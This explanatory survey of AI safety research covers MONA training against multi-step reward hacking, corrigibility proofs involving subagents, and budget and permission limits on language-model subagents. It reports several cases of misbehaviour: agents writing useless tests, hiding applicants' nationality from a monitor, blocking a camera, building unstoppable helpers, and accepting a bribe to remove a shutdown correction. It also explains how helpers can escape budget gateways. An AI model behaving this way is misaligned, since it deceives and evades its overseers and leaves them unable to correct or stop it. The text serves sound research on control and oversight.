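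Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Say the overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and useless ones 0.7, and the program then earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are useless. Ordinary training optimizes the total reward, which is 1.3 with thorough tests and 1.7 with useless ones, so the agent learns to write useless tests. Under MONA, only the 0.8 or 0.7 counts at the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the hack, as long as it doesn't rate the step that sets it up above honest work.

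Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive in training to control later situations or rewards. The agent can still gain by manipulating its current reward, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will achieve. Unlike Turner's intent verification, MONA involves no attempt to infer the purpose of each action.

### Three experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both methods the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected training on the first step.

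In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a solution. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. The solution's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and repeated each method with ten random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. When asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's solution sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests.

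The second environment used made-up applications for a $5,000 loan. The model summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Deciding by whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct answer 70% of the time, while deciding by nationality was always correct. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

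Over five seeds, the ordinary agent scored above this limit while almost entirely avoiding the monitor's penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, more negatively than Welsh applicants, who were always accepted. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

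The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded it indirectly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. In the main experiment, the overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already did the task as intended.

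An agent trained to look only one step ahead didn't block the camera, and agents blocked it more often the further ahead they looked. With errors added to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but some settings still gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In another test, an agent that had always blocked the camera stopped after training with MONA.

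The team also built an auction environment, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents such coordination.

### Forecasts that depend on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases its approval on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and used the reward from that copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the tone affected the copy's decisions.

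An accurate forecaster could cause the same problem without seeing any results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. An overseer who relied on their forecast would reward the hack without understanding it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal forecasts with learned ones. He trained one simple model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with results that the original team had released:

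| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's learned forecasts | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original data contained, but they aren't an independent replication. The third is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used a single seed. His method also needs a model that can predict hacking, whereas MONA was supposed to work even when the overseer couldn't detect hacking.

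### What MONA costs and what it misses

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. If the overseer could perfectly forecast the value of each action under the best policy, MONA would find that policy. If the forecasts assume that an expert will take over after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA can't easily learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. The team's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks it considered limited.

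The method doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming environment, an agent could read the tests and write a solution that returns the expected answers. A chatbot could earn approval by agreeing with whatever a user believes.

MONA also does not limit the total harm from steps that are each rewarded immediately. In the insulin simulator described earlier, a slightly smaller dose saves money straight away. A MONA agent would still have a reason to choose it at every step unless the overseer's forecasts accounted for the gradual damage to the patient's health. A total risk allowance could stop the agent after enough small risks, but only if the risk estimates included them.

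Farquhar and colleagues also stress that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step earns a high reward by itself, then discover the rest. A model might also hack its reward because of goals or habits it acquired elsewhere in training.

The designer has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable damage. Launching another capable agent may be too large a step by this standard, even if it takes only one command. The overseer would have to forecast everything the new agent might do, and training the first agent with MONA wouldn't remove the second agent's incentives to plan ahead.

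## Limits that pass to the agents an agent creates, 2015 to 2026

An overseer would not have to forecast everything a new agent might do if that agent had to obey the same limits as its creator. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied an early version of this idea to shutdown. It called an AI system *corrigible* if the system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Under the paper's requirements, such a system could create other agents only if those agents would also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, they could carry on after people switched off the original agent.

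### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has a normal reward for its task and a shutdown reward for stopping safely after a press. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing a press. If it is too high, the agent gains by causing one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers.

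The team examined a solution based on a technique of Armstrong's, which adds a correction f to the shutdown reward:

f = expected normal reward without a press − expected shutdown reward after a press

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. After a press, f is fixed and no longer affects the agent's choices, so the agent shuts down.

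The correction fails when the agent can build helpers. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey a stop signal takes slightly more work. With made-up numbers, the rewards are:

| | Stoppable machines | Unstoppable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward without a press | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown reward after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99.9 | 1,100 |
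| Total after a press | 99.9 | 100 |

If someone presses the button, the unstoppable machines are a disaster, but f rises enough to offset the agent's loss. The agent therefore chooses them for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how small the gain or how large the damage. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

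The agent may also build a device to press the button. In another of the team's examples, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points without a press. The correction always gives it that expected amount after a press, so building the arm is worth 10.

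A designer might penalize the agent for building anything without a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues thought this would only encourage the agent to look for helpers that the penalty's definition missed. They also didn't want an agent to put keeping its helpers stoppable above everything else, because it might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They left open how much an agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable.

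### The second assembly line

Koen Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a similar correction in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car it makes and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people no longer want petrol cars and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each one it makes. Without a correction, the agent gives up some production to lobby for a later button press, but it doesn't lobby when it has the full correction.

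Holtman then let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a subagent. For the same price, the agent could choose a line that stops when it sends a signal or one that ignores signals and never stops.

| Reward design | Second line | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | a lot, for a later press |
| Full correction | no preference | none |
| Full correction, plus a penalty for poor prospects after a press | stoppable | none |
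| 90% of the correction | stoppable | a little, for a later press |

Without a correction, the agent chooses the stoppable line because it expects to lose points for every petrol car made after the press. The full correction removes this motive. Write N for the value of continuing as normal and S for the value of what the agent can do after a press. With the full correction, the agent's total at the press is

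S + (N − S) = N

so S no longer matters. With 90% of the correction, the total is

S + 0.9 × (N − S) = 0.9N + 0.1S

Suppose that with two lines N is 400, while S is 100 if the second line can stop and −100 if it can't. The total is then 370 if the second line can stop and 350 if it can't, so the agent prefers a line that can stop. But both totals are below 400, so the agent also gains by delaying the press.

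The third design avoids this side effect with a penalty of 10,000 points at every step where S is below 5, which rules out the unstoppable line. The penalty is part of the normal reward, so it lowers N and affects the agent equally with or without a press. Holtman had introduced it to make the agent look after equipment it would need after a press. In one simulation, the factory would lose its ability to make electric cars at step 10 unless the agent made one car fewer at step 3, and with the correction alone the agent would not do so.

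The penalty applies only to helpers that reduce the reward after a press. Suppose the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The reward counts only finished cars, so an unstoppable engine line does not reduce it. None of the four designs therefore gives the agent a reason to make the engine line stoppable.

A designer could instead penalize every unstoppable subagent, but would then have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Holtman imagines a hobby club, founded and funded by the agent, where people build petrol engines for fun. After someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably stop funding the club. It is less clear whether the agent should disband the club or prevent its members from starting another with their own money.

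Holtman assumes in his proof that an advanced agent will mostly avoid this problem on its own, because it will want to control its subagents in case its plans change. His claim to meet the 2015 requirement on subagents depends on this assumption. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary agent but may be wrong for one with an impact penalty, since Armstrong's agent evaded such a penalty by giving up control of its subagent. If a subagent obeys only its creator, people can stop it only if the creator passes on the order.

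An agent can also create a successor by rewriting itself. Holtman's agent normally refused changes to its reward that would alter its behaviour, because the new version would score worse under its current reward. But when a character in the simulation offered it free petrol cars for deleting the correction from its reward, it refused four cars and accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward raised the number of cars needed to just over 5,000, but a large enough offer still worked.

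### Five ranked goals

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on the agent wanting stoppable helpers. In his framework, the action that starts a subagent also copies the agent's values into it. There are five of these, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gains a point for waiting for a person's approval and loses one for acting without it or switching itself off.
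2. **Access to the off switch.** It loses points for changing the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gains a point if everything it says is true and loses one otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It incurs a form of the AUP penalty, averaged over its beliefs about a situation it can only partly observe.
5. **The task.** It earns its ordinary reward, up to a fixed maximum.

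The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five terms, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of any of the first four. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects.

For the caution term, the weights depend on the smallest penalty that an irreversible action can have. If an agent can divide its impact into tiny pieces, that penalty may be too small to outweigh the task reward. Nayebi suggests two repairs, which have opposite effects on action splitting. One rounds every penalty up to a multiple of some unit. The other ignores penalties below a threshold and subtracts the threshold from larger ones. Suppose the unit and the threshold are both 0.05, and the agent can make a change of 1 in one step or in 100 equal steps:

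| Penalty | One step of 1 | 100 steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded up | 1 | 5 |
| Reduced by the threshold | 0.95 | 0 |

An agent can avoid the penalty under the threshold by splitting an action into smaller ones, whereas splitting increases the total penalty under rounding up. But rounding up also penalizes every trivial side effect as if it were five times as large.

### What the theorem guarantees over many rounds

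Nayebi's main theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. It allows for small errors in the learned values and in planning, and limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Its assumptions are very restrictive, however. Each of three safety margins, calculated from the weights, must be larger than

2 × B × γ/(1 − γ)

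where B is the largest total reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps with each round of delay. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on caution. B is more than four times that weight, because it includes all four safety weights and caution has the smallest. So the condition can hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, which means that γ must be below 1/9.

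Such an agent hardly plans ahead, since it values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one. The earlier AUP examples used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.996. An agent covered by the theorem would rarely find it worth several rounds to build a subagent, so the theorem does not cover most of the agents for which inheritance matters.

The limit on the probability of failure also weakens quickly over time. The formula multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. If γ is 0.05, the multiplier is about 168,000 after five rounds.

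The theorem also covers gradual loss of control through many small steps. Each action can raise a "control meter", which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). If the agent avoids the failures above for T rounds, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). With λ = 0.5 and T = 100, this upper bound is 99.9%, so it provides almost no assurance that the meter will stay below the halfway mark.

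Nayebi also explains why a parent can't rely on inspecting a new agent before starting it. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules, because such a program could also solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). A check over a fixed number of steps is possible and can be efficient, but it doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards.

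### Inheritance and the zero-penalty subagent

The caution term uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the original agent still has no penalty for doing nothing once its subagent exists. Nayebi doesn't discuss Armstrong's construction, in which the agent chose what its subagent would do, but inheritance blocks part of it. Under Nayebi's rules, the subagent also has to wait for approval and has its own AUP penalty, so the agent can't use it to act without restraint.

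This fails if an agent can create a subagent without using the official spawn action. Armstrong's agent built its robot through a series of ordinary actions, which don't copy values. A person would have to approve each of these steps, but might not realize that together they create a subagent. In Nayebi's model, the description of the world lists all active subagents, so a designer could penalize the agent if any of them lacked the five values. Outside the model, someone would have to compile that list.

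Inheritance also has a cost. If 20 subagents each take 100 actions and all wait for approval, people have 2,000 decisions to make.

Copying a limit to each subagent also doesn't limit their total impact. If an agent with an impact budget of 5 creates ten subagents with a budget of 5 each, the subagents can have a total impact of 50 while each stays within its budget. A stepwise penalty has a similar weakness, because each agent treats the changes the others have already made as part of its baseline.

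### What language-model subagents inherit

Language-model agents now start subagents routinely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, decides when to start subagents and how many. Subagents can start more subagents, so a single request can grow into a tree of agents. According to the independent site claudefa.st, when this nesting first became available, the official documentation still stated that subagents could not start others, so a developer who relied on it would have assumed a limit that no longer existed.

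Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. Developers can also define their own subagents and list the tools each may use. If they don't list any, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that starting a subagent restricts what it knows but not, by default, what it can do.

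Grida, a software project, has a stricter rule in its specification. A subagent may do something only if both its own permissions and its parent's allow it. For example, a parent that can read files but not change them can't create a subagent that changes them, whatever permissions it requests. This rule stops an agent from gaining permissions by delegating, but it doesn't limit how often the subagents use the permissions they have.

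Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes separate limits on how deeply subagents can nest, how many can run at once and how much the whole query can cost. According to Kelly, the defaults are three layers, 20 subagents at once across the whole tree, and no spending limit.

Of these limits, only the spending cap applies to the whole run. A limit of 20 subagents at a time still allows 200 in an hour if each takes six minutes. A $5 cap protects against this because every subagent's requests count toward the query's total. The query may end slightly above $5, since the program stops it only after the estimated cost reaches the cap.

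OpenClaw, another agent program, limits each agent to five active subagents by default, and agents at the maximum depth lose the tools for starting subagents. The total a per-agent limit allows grows with depth in the same way that a quantilizer's factor grows with the number of steps. If the maximum depth were three, the limit of five alone would allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents at once, while a limit of 20 for the whole tree would allow no more than 20 however deep the tree is.

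Subagents are designed to get around the limit on how much text a language model can consider at a time, called its *context window*. Each ordinary subagent starts with a fresh one. In *Changes to Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the main benefit of a simple subagent is that it can work without using up the parent's limited context. This limit is a technical constraint rather than a safety measure, but a designer who relied on it to keep an agent's tasks small would lose that protection once the agent could create subagents.

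Instructions are a weaker limit than the caps, which Claude Code enforces whatever the model does. Anthropic notes that its model Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models did. Under Claude Code's standard instructions, the model is not to start any unless someone asks, but the documentation advises developers to set the caps as well.

A subagent might also loosen its parent's limits by influencing the parent. Claude Code scans each subagent's final report for text that imitates the program's control messages or mentions settings that bypass permissions. It disables the imitations and adds a warning but leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so the parent still reads any misleading argument in the report.

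### Dividing a budget

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out a rule for passing on a budget without multiplying it. The allowances that a parent gives its children must add up to no more than its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k ≤ R_parent

The same rule applies when subagents delegate further. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 in reserve. It divides the rest among a researcher, an analyst and a writer in the ratio 3:2:1, so they get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the researcher gives 20,000 to an assistant, it has 25,000 left for itself, and the total is unchanged. If the researcher and its assistant finish after using 30,000 between them, the remaining 15,000 go back into the shared pool, which then holds 25,000 tokens.

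This rule would prevent the workaround in the earlier example, where an agent makes a change of 0.1 and starts a helper that makes the other 9.9. If the agent had a budget of 5 and used 0.1 itself, it could give the helper at most 4.9. Nobody would have to work out afterwards which of the helper's actions the agent caused, because the helper's budget would come out of the agent's in advance.

Ye and Tan compared eight popular agent frameworks. All could limit the number of iterations and the running time, but none had a rule that kept delegated budgets within the total. They tested their own version with three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a writer) on 50 topics, and the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total.

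One agent in the experiment used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one. A typical reserve of 10% to 15% of a 100,000-token budget, or 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, would not have covered the extra 16,000.

Budgets may also reduce performance. In another experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, they averaged about 3,500 tokens per problem. With no token limit and up to six rounds, they averaged about 34,600. The success rate was 52.9% with the limits and 60.0% without, but the difference was not statistically significant in an experiment of this size. The agents with limits also received regular updates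 on how much they had used, so the budget alone may not explain their lower token use.

### Permissions can be copied but budgets can't

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reviews several systems for passing authority from one agent to another. One of them, Attenuating Authorization Tokens, lets an agent give a helper a token that allows some or all of the actions its own token allows, without having to contact whoever issued the original.

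This works well for permissions, because two helpers can both be allowed to read a file without conflict. But if the agent has one payment left, two passes that each allow one payment would allow two in total. Another system, AIP, includes a spending ceiling in each pass, and the ceiling cannot rise as agents delegate. The ceiling applies to each pass separately, though, so an agent with a ceiling of $100 could give two helpers $100 each. Some other part of the system has to track the total.

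Even correct accounts can fail when messages get lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator may make two payments and gives one to each of two workers, A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After waiting for a while, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance.
4. The coordinator gives the allowance to B, which makes another payment.
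5. A's original payment then goes through.

The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although the allowances never appeared to exceed the budget. The mistake was treating a missing reply as proof that the payment hadn't happened.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to leave A's allowance in quarantine until there is reliable evidence about what happened to the payment. At every moment, the accounts must satisfy

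available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = total issued

After step 2 in the example, one payment is spent and one is quarantined, so B has nothing more to spend. If nobody ever finds out what happened, the system writes off A's allowance permanently. This keeps the total within the limit, but the coordinator may lose an allowance that no one used.

A broken network connection creates a similar trade-off. If two groups of agents can't communicate, they can't safely share an unused allowance, because neither would know whether the other had used it. The coordinator has to divide the budget beforehand, and one group may then run out while the other has plenty left.

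The accounts also have to handle agents with more than one parent. Suppose two workers ask the same specialist for help, and each passes on a reference to the same $10. If the specialist adds the references together, it appears to have $20. Zhu and Wang's system records where each allowance came from, so it counts the $10 only once.

The paper proves that its rules keep spending within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and late payments. It also reports exhaustive checks of small versions of the system and tests in which programs crashed partway through a transaction. The system was not tested in a real deployment.

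### Overruns and helpers outside the accounts

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two agents in an engineering team's four-agent research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They continued for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Each message was an ordinary request, and the system had no spending limit or stopping rule for the run. Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in working systems, compiled by the developers of a program that prevents agents from copying or reusing the same budget.

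The team itself had deployed all four agents behind the $47,000 bill, so this was not a case of an agent creating a helper to get around a limit. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's allowance can come out of its parent's. But if a person separately launches ten agents with a cap of $5 each, they can cooperate and spend $50 without any of them exceeding its cap, so the person or organization that launched them needs a budget for the whole group.

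Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction between subagents, which work within one session, and separate sessions that can exchange messages. It also describes "agent teams", which are groups of sessions that Claude starts and supervises. A safety limit should treat these sessions as subagents because an agent starts and directs them, even though Anthropic doesn't call them subagents.

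A budget also limits only what it measures. A subagent could delete a company's files using only a few cents' worth of tokens. Zhu and Wang therefore allow budgets for several quantities at once, such as money, risk and information disclosed to a particular recipient. In one of their examples, an agent may make at most 20 changes to a live computer system. Someone still has to decide which quantities to count and how much of each an action could use.

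Their proofs also assume that every action covered by the budget passes through a *gateway*, a program that checks for a valid allowance before letting the action go ahead. A company can set up a gateway for payments from its own accounts or changes to its own servers, but the gateway can't control a program that an agent has started on someone else's computer, or a person whom the agent has persuaded to do the work. These helpers don't need an allowance from the agent, so their actions are never counted against its budget.
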